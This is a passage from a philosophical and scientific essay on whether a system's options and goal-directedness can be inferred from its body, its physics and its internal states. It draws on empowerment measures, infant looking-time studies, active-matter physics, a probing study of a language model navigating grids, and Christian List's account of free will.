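Making the list takes some knowledge of anatomy or engineering. Legs and propellers are easy to spot, but someone who had never cut open a fish might list its fins and miss the swim bladder, a bag of gas that helps many fish stay at a given depth.

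We need to know what drives a part because many things move only when something else moves them. A weathervane, for example, turns only when the wind blows it. A toy car's wheel may be driven by a motor, or it may spin only when a child pushes the car. To tell these cases apart, we have to know where the energy comes from and what sets the part going. Control matters even in an animal, since an ant can't use a leg if the nerve that controls it has been cut.

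What a body's parts can do depends on physics and on the surroundings. The desert ants climbed over a V-shaped barrier on the way out, but smooth tape stopped them on the way back, although their legs were the same. Examining the ants alone would not have revealed the difference.

We can also use physics to rule out the rock hanging in the air, without having to think of everything that might count as an actuator. A 100-gram rock needs an upward push of about 1 newton to hang there, and the buoyancy of the air provides only about a two-thousandth of that. We only have to check that nothing in or on the rock could supply the rest.

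### Counting what a body can do

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv turned this kind of knowledge into a number. Their paper *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005) defines a system's *empowerment* as, roughly, how much difference its actuators can make to what its sensors later register. They intended it as something for an animal or robot to increase when it has nothing more specific to do, not as a test of whether it has goals. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject by Salge, Glackin and Polani, uses the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even when they have no bottle to open.

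To compute it, let A be a sequence of n actions and S the sensor reading afterwards. The *mutual information* I(A; S) is the number of bits that the reading reveals, on average, about which actions came before it. Empowerment is the largest value this can take over all ways of choosing the actions:

E = max I(A; S).

If every sequence of actions leads to one definite reading, E is log₂ of the number of different readings the system can bring about.

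At each step, an ant on an open grid can move one square north, south, east or west, or stay where it is, and it registers which square it is on. In n steps it can reach any one of 2n² + 2n + 1 squares.

| Steps | Sequences of actions | Squares within reach | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 2.32 |
| 2 | 25 | 13 | 3.70 |
| 3 | 125 | 25 | 4.64 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 61 | 5.93 |

The third column is much smaller than the second because many sequences end on the same square. Going north and then east ends on the same square as going east and then north, so the two sequences count as one.

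A rock scores 0, since it has no actuators. It still scores 0 if a careless tester gives it a list of eight actions, as long as she correctly specifies the result of each one, which is always that the rock rolls. With only one possible result, the score is log₂ 1, or 0. As Klyubin and colleagues put it, an agent with a hundred actions has no control if it always perceives the same result. This improves on MEG, a measure of goal-directedness that gave the same rock a higher score just because the tester's list was longer.

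However, the tester has to fill in the results correctly. If she wrongly assumes that trying to float would make the rock float, and that the rock would register the difference, it scores 1 bit. The empowerment score is therefore correct only if the three steps above were done correctly. We can use it to state what we have learned from examining the body, but we still have to examine the body first.

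The surroundings affect the score too. Recall the mouse on ice, which goes the way it intended 75% of the time and otherwise slides to the opposite square. On a dry floor, its choice between left and right would be worth 1 bit. On the ice it is worth

1 + 0.75 log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 log₂ 0.25 = 0.19 bits.

If the mouse were equally likely to slide either way, the choice would be worth nothing, even though its legs would work just as well.

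What a system can sense matters as much as what it can move. Klyubin and colleagues added to the grid a box that the agent could push. If the agent perceived the box, its five-step empowerment rose from 5.93 bits to as much as 7.79 near the box. If it didn't, its empowerment stayed at 5.93, although it could push the box just as far. Their companion paper, also called *Empowerment*, gives another example. A neurosurgeon might notice that you can make a particular neuron fire, but if you never perceive any result, you will never know you have this power.

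A score of 0 means that a system has no influence it can perceive, though it may still have options. A rock given options but no senses would score 0, just like an ordinary rock. The score also depends on what we choose to count as the sensor. If the ant registers only how far east or west it is, three steps can produce seven different readings instead of 25, and its empowerment falls from 4.64 bits to 2.81. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) describes the sensor as selecting the parts of the future that the agent "seeks to control". On that description, we would need some idea of what the ant wants before we could measure its empowerment.

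### What babies expect of a box

Vaniver's suggestion was partly a claim about how people think, and psychologists have tested similar claims on infants. They usually measure how long infants look at something, assuming that infants look longer at what surprises them.

One of these experiments closely resembles Vaniver's floating rock. *Domain-specific perceptual causality in children depends on the spatio-temporal configuration* reports that Luo and colleagues showed five-month-olds a box that either moved by itself or moved only when a hand pushed it. When someone let go of the box and it stayed in mid-air, the infants who had seen only the hand move it were surprised, but those who had seen it move by itself were not.

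This supports the idea that people form expectations about what a thing can do, not just what it will do. But the infants saw no actuators, and they judged the box by how it had moved before, which is behavioural evidence.

Infants seem to expect an object that moves by itself to have something inside driving it. In *Infants Attributions of Insides and Animacy in Causal Interactions* (2022), ten-month-olds saw that objects with fur or feathers were hollow. They looked longer at objects that had moved by themselves than at similar objects that a person had moved in exactly the same way. Appearance may also matter. In another experiment, a plain box bumped into a furry object and set it moving, and infants looked longer when the furry object was hollow than when the box was.

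### The lamp and the blanket

A more famous experiment, by Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002), seemed to show that infants consider what a person could have done instead. Fourteen-month-olds watched an adult switch on a lamp by pressing it with her forehead. Some saw her do this with her hands free, while others saw her pretend to be cold and use both hands to hold a blanket around herself. A week later, 69% of the infants who had seen her hands free pressed the lamp with their own heads, compared with 21% of those who had seen her hands occupied. All of them also used their hands.

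Gergely and colleagues thought the infants were reasoning about the adult's options. If her hands were free and she still used her head, using the head probably had some advantage. If her hands were busy, she used her head because she had to, and an infant with free hands had no reason to copy her. In Sen's notation, which records options along with choices, the adult with free hands did head/{head, hands} and the adult with busy hands did head/{head}. The movement was the same, but the infants seemed to read the difference in options from the state of the adult's body.

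But the blanket also made her look strange. In *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) suspected that it had distracted the infants from what she did with her head. They repeated the two original conditions and added two more. In one, the adult wore the blanket from the start of a five-minute warm-up, so that the infants could get used to it. In the other, her hands were free but she put two red smiley faces on the table.

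| What the infants saw | Infants who copied the head touch |
|---|---|
| Hands free | 10 of 14 |
| Hands free, smiley faces on the table | 8 of 15 |
| Hands occupied, blanket new | 4 of 14 |
| Hands occupied, blanket familiar | 11 of 15 |

If infants were reasoning about the adult's options, the figure in the bottom row should have been low, because her hands were just as busy and had been for longer, but it was as high as in the top row. (The effect of the smiley faces is less clear, since 8 of 15 isn't significantly different from either original result.) Beisert and colleagues conclude that their results rule out the rational-action explanation. That may be too strong, because the adult played ball with the infant without using her hands during the warm-up, and an infant might have taken the head touch as part of the same game. Still, distraction explains the results more simply.

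Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017) describe a third explanation in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*. When infants lean forward, they put their hands on the table for balance, so Paulus and colleagues proposed that infants find the movement easier to copy from an adult who does the same. Infants did copy an adult more often when her hands were on the table, even if each hand was holding a ball. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012) reply in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation* that these results have other explanations too.

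Heimann and colleagues then tested 63 children and found no significant difference between seeing the adult's hands and seeing them covered. The adult in this study didn't pretend to be cold, so the children may have had less reason to think her hands were busy. Heimann and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which twelve-month-olds did distinguish the two cases, but only when the adult's hands were tied to the table. Infants may need an obvious restriction before they take account of what a person can do. The lamp experiment is therefore weak evidence that infants read other people's options from their bodies.

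### One object or two

A thing's options also depend on what is around it. In *Can a Self-Propelled Box Have a Goal?*, Luo and Baillargeon (2005) found that five-month-olds attribute goals to things that aren't human. *Do Great Minds Prefer Alike?* describes the method such studies use. Infants watch something repeatedly approach one object while another object stands nearby. Later they look longer if it goes to the other object, as though they expected it to keep its preference. But if the second object was missing at the start, they look about equally long whichever object it approaches.

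The usual explanation relies on a simple version of the action-set problem. *The Development of Infants' Use of Novel Verbal Information*, which reports a similar experiment with a person's hand, points out that the person might reach for the only object simply because nothing else is there. Infants apparently understand that when there is only one object and one path to it, taking that path doesn't show a preference.

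They may still see a goal. A box that approaches the only object in the room may well be trying to reach it, just as an ant may be after the only drop of sugar on a table. *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers* makes a related objection. If we know that one animal is chasing another, we expect the chase to continue when a third animal turns up, even if we don't know which of the two the chaser prefers. So a goal may not require an alternative object, though a preference does. The box must still have some alternative to approaching, such as staying where it is, for us to say that it chose to approach.

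### Where the inference goes wrong

We might miss an actuator. A rock could contain a small fan behind a closed hatch, which nobody would find by looking at the outside. Searching more carefully reduces this risk, but we would find only mechanisms that we recognise. If the gifted rock floats by some means unknown to physics, we will see an ordinary rock when we cut it open. In practice we can ignore this possibility, because we have excellent evidence about how things stay up. We got that evidence from centuries of physics, though, and not from examining the rock in the bowl.

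A harder problem is that a body may be capable of actions its controller can't select. Imagine a robot ant whose legs can make all five moves on the grid, but whose circuits can only send the signal for "north". If we operate the legs ourselves, the robot can reach five squares in one step, which gives 2.32 bits. If we consider only the signals its circuits can send, it can reach one square, which gives 0 bits. Klyubin and colleagues avoid this problem by imagining an agent with "free will" that can perform any sequence of actions. That is a reasonable way to define how much a body can do, but it leaves out whatever decides what the body does.

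Real ants raise the same difficulty. The ants that Wehner and colleagues repeatedly moved sideways never learned to run straight to the nest. Their legs could easily have carried them there, so someone who inferred their options from their legs would say that they kept passing over a better route. But that route may never have been open to them because of the way their nervous systems store directions.

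A person who can't move at all may still badly want a glass of water. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* that the brain's capacity for agency doesn't shrink just because the body can't carry out what it intends. But a person who could affect nothing they perceived would score 0 on the empowerment measure, the same as the rock. Lacking actuators is therefore good evidence that a thing can't act and weaker evidence that it has no goals. We also find nothing inside the rock that could want anything, which is why we don't suspect it of having goals.

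Calling a part an actuator may also assume what we are trying to find out. Suppose a hollow rock contains a loose pebble that can sit in a slot on the left or the right. When the rock reaches the bottom of the bowl, it leans towards the pebble. If we treat the pebble's position as the action and the angle of the rock as the sensor reading, the rock has 1 bit of empowerment. The formula allows this, although it seems absurd. If we exclude the pebble because the rock doesn't *use* it to lean, whereas an ant uses its legs to get about, we are already assuming that the ant does things and the rock doesn't. Klyubin and colleagues don't have this problem because they start with an agent that already has a sensor and an actuator.

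We could try to define an actuator without mentioning agents, as a part that responds to signals from elsewhere in the system. This works for the hollow rock, since it counts the legs but not the pebble. But it also makes the boiler an actuator of the thermostat, and it depends on what we count as a signal. If a crack spreading through the rock dislodged the pebble, we would have to explain why the crack wasn't a signal.

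Even where the inference works, the test is no longer purely behavioural, because it relies on examining the system's parts. We can also learn about actuators from behaviour, for instance by stimulating a nerve and watching the leg move, but this is the behaviour of a part we singled out by opening the ant. The experiment shows that the nerve can move the leg. We would still have to find out whether anything in the ant can make the nerve fire.

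### Three ways to process information

Once we have opened the system up, we may as well look at more than its actuators. Kagan and colleagues think that behaviour alone is inadequate for detecting agency, partly because a system's results depend on its circumstances. The best poker player at the table can lose to bad cards. They propose sorting systems by how they turn inputs into outputs:

- A Class I system reacts to its present input and has no memory.
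- A Class II system has a memory, so past inputs also affect its response, but it always follows the same rule.
- A Class III system changes the rule itself as a result of its own earlier activity.

Apart from noise, the output of the simplest Class III system at time t is R_t = T_t[I_t], where I_t is the input and T_t is the current rule. The rule then changes to T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R_t), so each response can affect how the system handles the next input. Kagan and colleagues argue that only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are.

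The rock in syrup does better on this scale than one might expect. If we tilt its bowl so that the lowest point moves to b, the rock's velocity is

v = −k(x − b).

This is the equation of a low-pass filter, a circuit of a resistor and a capacitor that smooths sudden changes in voltage. Here the input is the position of the lowest point and the output is the position of the rock. Kagan and colleagues put low-pass filters in Class II, so the rock belongs there too. They put the classical on/off thermostat in Class I, below the rock. However, they also list a "bang-bang" thermostat in Class II, and that is usually another name for an on/off thermostat.

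The border between these two classes isn't entirely clear. Kagan and colleagues say that we can work out a Class I system's input from its output, but that a Class II system changes the information irreversibly. Yet we can reverse what the rock does, since b = x + v/k. With k = 0.5 per second, a rock at 4 cm moving outwards at 2.5 cm per second must be heading for a lowest point at 9 cm.

The border of Class III matters more for the rock and the ant. The rock is below Class III because its k stays the same however often it rolls. Ants that have fallen into a pit respond differently to the same views on their next trip, which puts them in Class III.

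But a very soft rock might wear away a little each time it moved. A smaller rock moves more slowly through syrup, so the rock's own past motion would change its k, and it would meet the formal definition of Class III. Kagan and colleagues claim only that an agent must be in Class III, so this doesn't contradict them, but it does mean we can't treat every Class III system as an agent. We also can't work out a system's options from its class, because a gifted rock that followed a fixed rule would be in the same class as an ordinary one.

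### A map inside a language model

We could also look inside a system for its beliefs. This might let us recognise that an ant is goal-directed even if it fails the Intentional Agency Experiment, when it fails only because it doesn't know the shortest path. If we could find out where the ant thought the sugar was, we could check whether its choice made sense given that belief.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, for goal-directedness. The model received a text version of a grid with walls and had to reach a goal square by moving up, down, left or right. Since the researchers built the grid, they knew which moves were available and what each would do, so they didn't have to infer the action set.

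The model made the best possible move 97% of the time on grids of 7 by 7 squares and 79% of the time on grids of 15 by 15. To find out why it went wrong, Arghal and colleagues trained *probes*, small programs for reading information from a model's internal activity. The probes recovered an approximate map, with about 70% of squares labelled correctly. Even on the largest grids, their top predictions for the positions of the model and the goal were within two squares of the true positions on average.

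The researchers then worked out the best moves on the recovered map. On average, 58% of the model's mistakes on the real grid were correct moves on this map. They conclude that many of the model's failures came from a poor picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

This is a sensible way to treat mistakes, but the 58% overstates the evidence. With only four possible moves, a wrong move will sometimes be the best one on a blurred map by coincidence. Across all moves, the recovered map also predicted the model's behaviour slightly less well than the real grid did, at about 83% against 87%. Arghal and colleagues suggest this is because they reduced each blurred position to a single square. When they allowed for several possible positions, the map accounted for more of the moves, but it also became easier to fit.

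A successful probe also may not show that a system has a map of its goal. We have already seen that b = x + v/k, so a probe with access to the rock's position and velocity could locate the bottom of the bowl, the rock's "goal", exactly. But the rock has no map, and its velocity carries information about the lowest point only because the slope is pushing it there.

To show that a system uses a map, we have to change the map and see whether the system's behaviour changes to match. Arghal and colleagues made preliminary attempts at this by replacing parts of the model's internal activity with activity from grids where the goal or the model's position was different. This affected the model's moves only when they replaced activity in all the layers at once, and only at certain points in the text. They regard the causal link between the map and the moves as an open question.

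Biologists have better evidence of this kind for ants, and they got it without dissecting them. They carried ants sideways, which made the stored vector wrong, and the ants ran where it pointed.

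## Separating active from passive matter

To list a system's actuators, we have to open it up or already know how such things work. In the comments on *The Intentional Agency Experiment*, Vaniver also suggests treating some matter as a passive baseline and identifying active matter by contrast, which might not require either. Passive matter can move dramatically, as in a landslide, so "passive" can't just mean "motionless". Physicists have studied the idea closely and parts of it work well, though Vaniver expected it to run into trouble on close inspection.

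### What physicists mean by active matter

Physicists use the term *active matter* for collections of things that each consume energy where they are and use it to move, such as swimming bacteria or a flock of birds. There is no agreed definition, as te Vrugt, Liebchen and Cates (2025), in *What exactly is 'active matter'?*, show by comparing six from the research literature. They extract four criteria:

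- The system stays out of equilibrium, at least until its fuel runs out. (At equilibrium, a system has settled down and no energy flows through it.)
- Energy reaches each unit directly, not just through the outer boundary of the whole system.
- This energy produces motion or forces.
- The direction of the motion depends on an asymmetry that would not exist without the unit.

One example is a Janus particle, a tiny ball with a platinum side and a silica side. In hydrogen peroxide, the platinum speeds up the breakdown of the peroxide into water and oxygen. The resulting difference in concentrations between the two sides drives the particle along. If we turn the particle round, it heads the other way.

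A rock on the side of a bowl rolls down whichever way we turn it, because the slope sets its direction. The rock therefore counts as passive, but only narrowly. According to te Vrugt and colleagues, particles sinking through a liquid meet the first three criteria and fail only the last. Physicists often relax that last criterion, since they also count particles that merely swell and shrink as active.

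### Films that run backwards

Physicists can sometimes detect activity from motion alone. At equilibrium, any change happens as often as its reverse, a condition they call *detailed balance*. Suppose a particle moves between three places, A, B and C, and we count its moves for an hour.

| Move | At equilibrium | Driven |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 30 | 40 |
| B to A | 30 | 20 |
| B to C | 30 | 40 |
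| C to B | 30 | 20 |
| C to A | 30 | 40 |
| A to C | 30 | 20 |

In both columns, the particle enters and leaves each place 60 times. But in the right-hand column it also makes a net 20 circuits an hour from A to B to C and back to A. That can't go on at equilibrium, so something must be supplying energy.

We can also think of this as trying to tell whether a film of the particle is running backwards. Someone who knows the driven particle's rates will find each move in the A–B–C direction twice as probable if the film is running forwards as if it is running backwards. These moves outnumber the others by about one a minute, so after five minutes the odds are roughly 2⁵, or 32 to 1, that the film is running forwards. With the equilibrium particle, the odds stay even however long the film lasts.

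*Time Irreversibility and Criticality in the Motility of a Flagellate Microorganism* (Wan and Goldstein, 2018) applies this idea to a single-celled marine alga that has no nervous system and swims with eight whip-like flagella. The alga is always in one of three states: stopped, swimming forwards (a "run") or jerking suddenly for less than a tenth of a second (a "shock"). Wan and Goldstein tracked the cells' speeds to sort their motion into these states, and recorded 1,377 changes of state in 233 cells.

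| Current state | Chance that a stop comes next | Chance that a run comes next | Chance that a shock comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | – | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Run | 0.21 | – | 0.79 |
| Shock | 0 | 1 | – |

Under detailed balance, multiplying the chances round the loop would give the same result in both directions. From stop to shock to run to stop, the product is 0.94 × 1 × 0.21, or about 0.20. In the other direction it is 0, because no cell went straight from a shock to a stop. Even if Wan and Goldstein missed a few rare cases, that wouldn't explain the difference, because about four in five shocks would have to lead straight to a stop for the two products to match.

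The method also works on parts of cells. *Researchers find that the equilibrium of living cells is unsteady* (2016), a news item from the Dutch research organisation NWO-I, reports that the seemingly random motion of hair-like structures on kidney cells is cyclical.

### When the film looks the same either way

However, the method can miss activity. *Partial Entropy production of active particles with hidden states in potentials* (Knight and Pruessner, 2026) considers a particle that swims left or right at a fixed speed and switches direction at random. If we can see only its position, a film of it looks equally natural played forwards or backwards, even though the particle is using energy the whole time.

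Putting the particle in a bowl reveals that it is active. If it swims at 5 cm per second in the usual bowl of syrup, with k = 0.5 per second, then 4 cm from the bottom the slope adds or subtracts 2 cm per second, so the particle climbs at 3 cm per second and descends at 7. A film running backwards would show it climbing at 7 cm per second and descending at 3.

But even the bowl doesn't reveal every active particle. If the particle's propulsion varies smoothly at random with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, and the bowl's restoring force grows in proportion to distance, the particle's path still looks the same forwards and backwards in time. Knight and Pruessner show that this is special to this combination of propulsion and bowl.

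Knight, Kaveh and Pruessner (2025) had earlier studied particles that aren't in a bowl, in *Self-propulsion symmetries determine entropy production of active particles with hidden states*. They found that the visible path looks reversible exactly when reversing time and swapping left with right together leave the statistics of the hidden propulsion unchanged. Other particles leave a trace of irreversibility in their paths, but it can be very faint. If a particle has no overall drift and its propulsion is weak, halving the propulsion speed makes the trace at least 64 times smaller.

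Pushing a system can reveal more than watching it. At equilibrium, there is a fixed relation between how much something jiggles by itself and how readily it moves when pushed. *Broken detailed balance and non-equilibrium dynamics in living systems* (Gnesotto, Mura and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment that measured both quantities in tiny bundles of hairs in a frog's ear, using a glass fibre attached to the tip of a bundle. The bundle jiggled much more than its response to pushes would allow at equilibrium, so it must have had an internal source of energy.

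### A rock that runs out of height

It is also easy to tell when a film of a rock rolling down through syrup is running backwards, because the rock creeps up the side. While it rolls, the rock is out of equilibrium, like the alga.

Where their energy comes from is a better way to tell the rock from the ant than how soon they stop. The rock soon stops, but so will an ant that never eats, and a boulder may roll down a mountain for longer than a match burns. The source of energy was also Rosenblueth and colleagues' reason for calling a thrown object passive. A 100-gram rock that starts 1 cm above the bottom of the bowl has about 0.01 joules to lose. On a level table, it has no height to lose and stays where it is. An ant on the same table can walk about because it carries a store of energy and releases it through its own muscles.

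This suggests a simple behavioural test: putting the thing on a level surface in still air and seeing whether it starts moving by itself. Ants pass and ordinary rocks fail. The test doesn't require a list of actions or a candidate goal, so neither of Vaniver's objections applies.

### Where the trouble starts

The test relies on a distinction between energy that a thing releases itself and energy that comes from its surroundings. Te Vrugt and colleagues explain that this distinction depends on how we describe the system. If we leave gravity out of our description, a sinking particle seems to propel itself downwards. Grains hopping on a vibrating plate are active if we describe only the grains, but not if we include the plate that drives them. If we could describe every atom in the universe using classical physics, nothing would count as active, because energy would only be passing between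 atoms.

They reply that we can still ask which descriptions are useful. We can predict roughly where a swimming bacterium will go from its position and orientation, without tracking its food, but to predict where a sinking particle will go, we also need to know about gravity.

This seems right in general, but it depends on where we make the predictions. In a single laboratory, the rule "rocks propel themselves downwards at 9.8 metres per second squared" correctly predicts how rocks fall, but it fails on the Moon. So we need to observe a thing in several settings, or already know some physics, before we can say which energy is its own. The passive baseline is therefore partly a choice of description, though not an arbitrary one.

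A more serious problem is that many active things don't seem to have goals. A wind-up toy mouse sets off across a level table. A grass fire releases energy wherever it burns, and it may spread around a damp patch and continue on the other side. Janus particles meet all four criteria for active matter. Few people would say that any of these is trying to get somewhere.

They don't seem to have options either. A Janus particle may go in any direction, but only because collisions with the surrounding molecules keep turning it. Similarly, the rock balanced on a mountain peak can fall in several directions but can't choose one. Being active is therefore not enough to have an action set.

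### What a bird knows about its forest

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, propose a measure that excludes most of these cases. They ask whether a system's information about its surroundings helps the system persist. They imagine scrambling that information and checking whether the system still lasts as long.

If we swap rocks between fields, they should crumble no faster over the next year. If we move hurricanes to other places with warm sea and cool air, they should last about as well over the next hour. A grass fire would also burn just as well in another dry field. But if we move birds that have hidden food to unfamiliar forests, they won't find their food, and more of them will die within a year, because their memories were helping to keep them alive.

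They also work through a model in which food is in one of five places in a row. The searcher starts in the middle and knows where the food is, which is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits of information. It can eat at once if the food is in any of the three central places, so it gains nothing by distinguishing between them. It needs to know only whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or in between. That takes 1.37 bits, and we could scramble the rest without affecting its survival.

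Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that the more information of this kind a physical system has, the more it is an autonomous agent. Homing ants probably have a lot of it. The ants that experimenters carried sideways had to search for the nest, and searching on a hot salt pan presumably kills some ants.

However, some rocks could score well too. Suppose we find lumps of rock salt only in deserts and lumps of granite only in rainy valleys. If we shuffle their locations, much of the salt will dissolve. So the match between rock and place helped the salt last, although the salt did nothing to use it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's second measure should avoid this problem because it scrambles only the information that a system picks up as it goes along. A bacterium that keeps checking which way the food is would still score well, but the salt wouldn't.

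The measure also counts only information that affects survival. A robot that fetches balls may need a lot of information about where they are, but if it lasts just as long without fetching any, this information adds nothing to its score. The results depend on how we separate the system from its surroundings, and on the timescale. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest looking for the choices that give the highest scores, but they leave this for future work.

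Even a high score doesn't show that a system has options. The bird flies to a different tree if it remembers hiding its food there, so its behaviour depends on what it knows. But given what it remembers, it might not have been able to fly anywhere else.

### Where the starting point goes

*The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (Samengo, 2017) starts from the fact that goal-directed systems reach the same end from many different beginnings. A football can start almost anywhere on the pitch and still end up in the goal. If we see only the end, we can't tell where the ball started. Information about the starting point has disappeared from the system we are watching, which physicists describe as a fall in the system's entropy.

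But the basic laws of physics are reversible, so this information can't vanish. Samengo argues that a goal-directed system must pass it on to something else. Her example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that guards a door between two chambers of gas. It lets molecules through from right to left but not the other way. Eventually all the gas is on the left, so it appears to have the goal of shrinking. The demon's memory now holds the information about where the molecules began. If we count the demon as part of the system, no information has been lost and the entropy hasn't fallen.

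The rock in syrup also meets this condition. If it starts anywhere within 10 cm of the bottom, it is within about 0.7 mm of the bottom ten seconds later. The information about its starting point has gone into the motion of the syrup's molecules. If we drained the syrup and removed all other friction, the rock would swing back and forth forever, and we could work out its starting point from the swing. On this account, the syrup would give the rock its goal, which is hard to believe.

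Samengo could reply that observers ascribe purposes to something whose entropy falls only when the source of order isn't obvious or is too hard to track, and when doing so helps them predict its behaviour. With the rock, slope and friction are simple enough to track. But then whether observers ascribe a purpose depends mostly on how a goal compares with a mechanical description, and less on the fall in entropy.

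She also points out that reaching a goal repeatedly takes a steady supply of order and a way to get rid of waste. An animal takes in food and oxygen and gives off carbon dioxide, water and heat. The rock can reach the bottom only once unless someone lifts it again. This distinguishes the ant from the rock but not from a flame, which also takes in fuel and gives off waste.

Samengo concludes that whether a system is goal-directed depends on what an observer counts as the agent. We can still test for goal-directedness once we have chosen the agent, just as we can tell whether a region's population is falling once we have drawn its borders. But such a test may not separate a rock from an ant, because both can pass when each is counted as an agent.

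### Options and stored energy

A thing can have an action set without being visibly active. A cat crouching at a mousehole may hardly move for an hour, although it could pounce or walk away at any moment.

Access to usable energy is probably necessary. At equilibrium, every change is as likely as its reverse, so a system with no energy to draw on couldn't dependably do one thing instead of another. The system may need only a tiny amount, and most of the energy for its movement can come from elsewhere. A glider pilot, for example, stays up on rising air and uses her own strength only to move the controls.

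This gives us a way to look for the gifted rock, which could float but always rolls. A 100-gram rock would need about 0.01 joules to rise 1 cm from the bottom of the bowl. But if it never floats, it may never use that energy, so we would have to search the rock and its surroundings for a source.

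## What "could have" means if physics fixes what happens

Suppose we cut open the rock and find a charged battery and a small fan strong enough to lift it. We would naturally say that the rock could have floated. But if physics fixes what happens, the exact state of the fan, the battery and their surroundings had already determined that the fan would stay off. Likewise, when an ant takes the twig, the exact state of its nerves and surroundings had ruled out the stone and the sand before it set off. On this strict reading, every system has exactly one possible action at every moment. The ant's list shrinks from {twig, stone, sand} to {twig}, which gives it no more options than an ordinary rock.

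Physics may leave some events to chance, as it does on the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics. That wouldn't help much, because something that can happen to an ant by chance isn't necessarily something the ant can do.

A traditional answer is that "the ant could have crossed the sand" means that the ant would have crossed it if it had tried. This can be true even if physics guaranteed that the ant wouldn't try. The answer also distinguishes the rock with the fan from an ordinary rock, which has no means of trying. The philosopher Christian List (2011), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, objects that this answer is too permissive. Some people may have an obsession so deep that they could never try to act against it. They would succeed if they tried, but we wouldn't say that they could have done otherwise. The same might be true of the desert ants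 that never learned to run straight to the nest, although their legs could have carried them there.

### Leaving out detail

Gietelink Oldenziel told Vaniver instead that options exist only in a coarse-grained description. He said that within a suitably deterministic framework, a human has no more actions than a rock does.

List shows how this can work even if physics is deterministic. A coarse description such as "a hungry ant stands where three paths begin" fits a huge number of exact physical states, which differ in where each molecule is. The exact state determines the coarse description, but two exact states that share a description can have different futures.

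| Coarse description | Future from one exact state | Future from another exact state |
|---|---|---|
| Rock on the left side of a bowl | Rolls to the bottom | Rolls to the bottom |
| Ant where three paths begin | Takes the twig | Crosses the sand |
| Rock balanced on a peak | Falls north | Falls south |

Each exact state in the table has only one future. But given only the coarse description, the ant may do either of two things. In List's model, physics is deterministic if any two exact histories that agree up to some moment also agree forever after. Even then, two coarse histories can agree up to some moment and later diverge.

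List gives two reasons for using the coarse description when we ask what an agent can do. The first is that it fits the ordinary meaning of "can". The linguist Angelika Kratzer proposed that "can" always means "can in view of something". In view of our bodies, we can walk but not fly. In view of the available transport, we can fly from London to Paris. An ant can cross sand in view of its legs but not in view of the exact state of every molecule in and around it, and people hardly ever use "can" in the second sense.

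The other reason comes from science. Economists and psychologists explain what people do by assuming that people have several options, and adding an option can change what a theory predicts even if nobody chooses it. List argues that we should believe in the options that our best theories of behaviour need, just as we believe in electrons because our best theories of physics need them.

One objection is that the extra futures only reflect our ignorance, since anyone who knew the exact state would know that the ant was going to take the twig. List, in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, replies that this merely repeats the assumption that physics is deterministic. Whether coarse histories branch depends on the coarse states, not on what anybody knows.

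Other philosophers doubt List's account. In *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon?*, Gebharter (2020) builds a simple probabilistic model from assumptions he thinks List has to accept, and in that model physical determinism rules out doing otherwise at the level of agents. *On the foundations of the problem of free will* also argues that List's solution doesn't satisfactorily allow an agent to do otherwise. In *Free Will and Modal Responsibility*, Knowles thinks philosophers underrate the idea that what counts as possible depends on context, but finds List's version of it questionable.

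Even if List is right, the number of possible futures depends on how much detail we leave out. If we say only that a rock is somewhere on the side of a bowl, it may roll left or right. If we also say which side, it has one possible future. Similarly, a thermostat may turn the boiler on or leave it off if our description omits the temperature. To make an ant's course predictable, we might have to add its hunger, the wind and the vector it has stored, but biologists can already predict much of a homing ant's course from the vector alone. List accepts that if our best psychology turned out to be deterministic, people would have no alternatives in his sense. Such a discovery seems considerably more likely for ants than for people.

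### The rock on a peak

The last row of the table is a more serious problem. The coarse description of the rock on the peak doesn't determine which way it will fall, so its futures branch just as the ant's do. If branching were enough to have options, this rock would have as many as the ant.

Gietelink Oldenziel raised the case himself and denied that the rock has possible actions. He took an action to be the answer a system gives when we ask it to consider a hypothetical situation, and he held that we can't ask this of a rock or an ant. On his account, then, the ant has no actions either, which is hard to reconcile with his suggestion that an ant might pass some rounds of the experiment.

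List replies that there are two kinds of branching, randomness and the availability of options. Options matter when we explain behaviour by distinguishing what an agent could choose from what it will choose, often for reasons we can understand. Martin Luther, for example, refused to withdraw his criticism of the Catholic Church and supposedly said that he could do no other. List thinks Luther could have withdrawn it, but that only refusing fitted his convictions. The rock has no convictions, so we can't explain in this way why it falls north rather than south. List also mentions a stricter definition, on which an agent can do something only if the coarse description allows it and the agent would succeed if it tried. This excludes the rock too, because it can't try to fall north.

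This distinction is sensible, but it means that coarse-graining doesn't separate the ant from the rock on the peak. A theory of agents can separate them if it applies to the ant and not to the rock. But then we have to decide which things are agents before we can say what their options are, whereas the Intentional Agency Experiment uses a list of options to find out whether something is an agent.

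List could reply that we should decide both at once, by asking whether treating a thing as an agent with options explains it better than a description without them. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, applies this standard to a thermostat. We can say that it chooses whether to heat because of what it believes about the room, but a mechanical description works equally well and is by some standards simpler. List therefore sees no need to treat it as choosing anything. He concludes the same about a chess computer, because we can also describe it by a fixed rule that leads from each position to the next.

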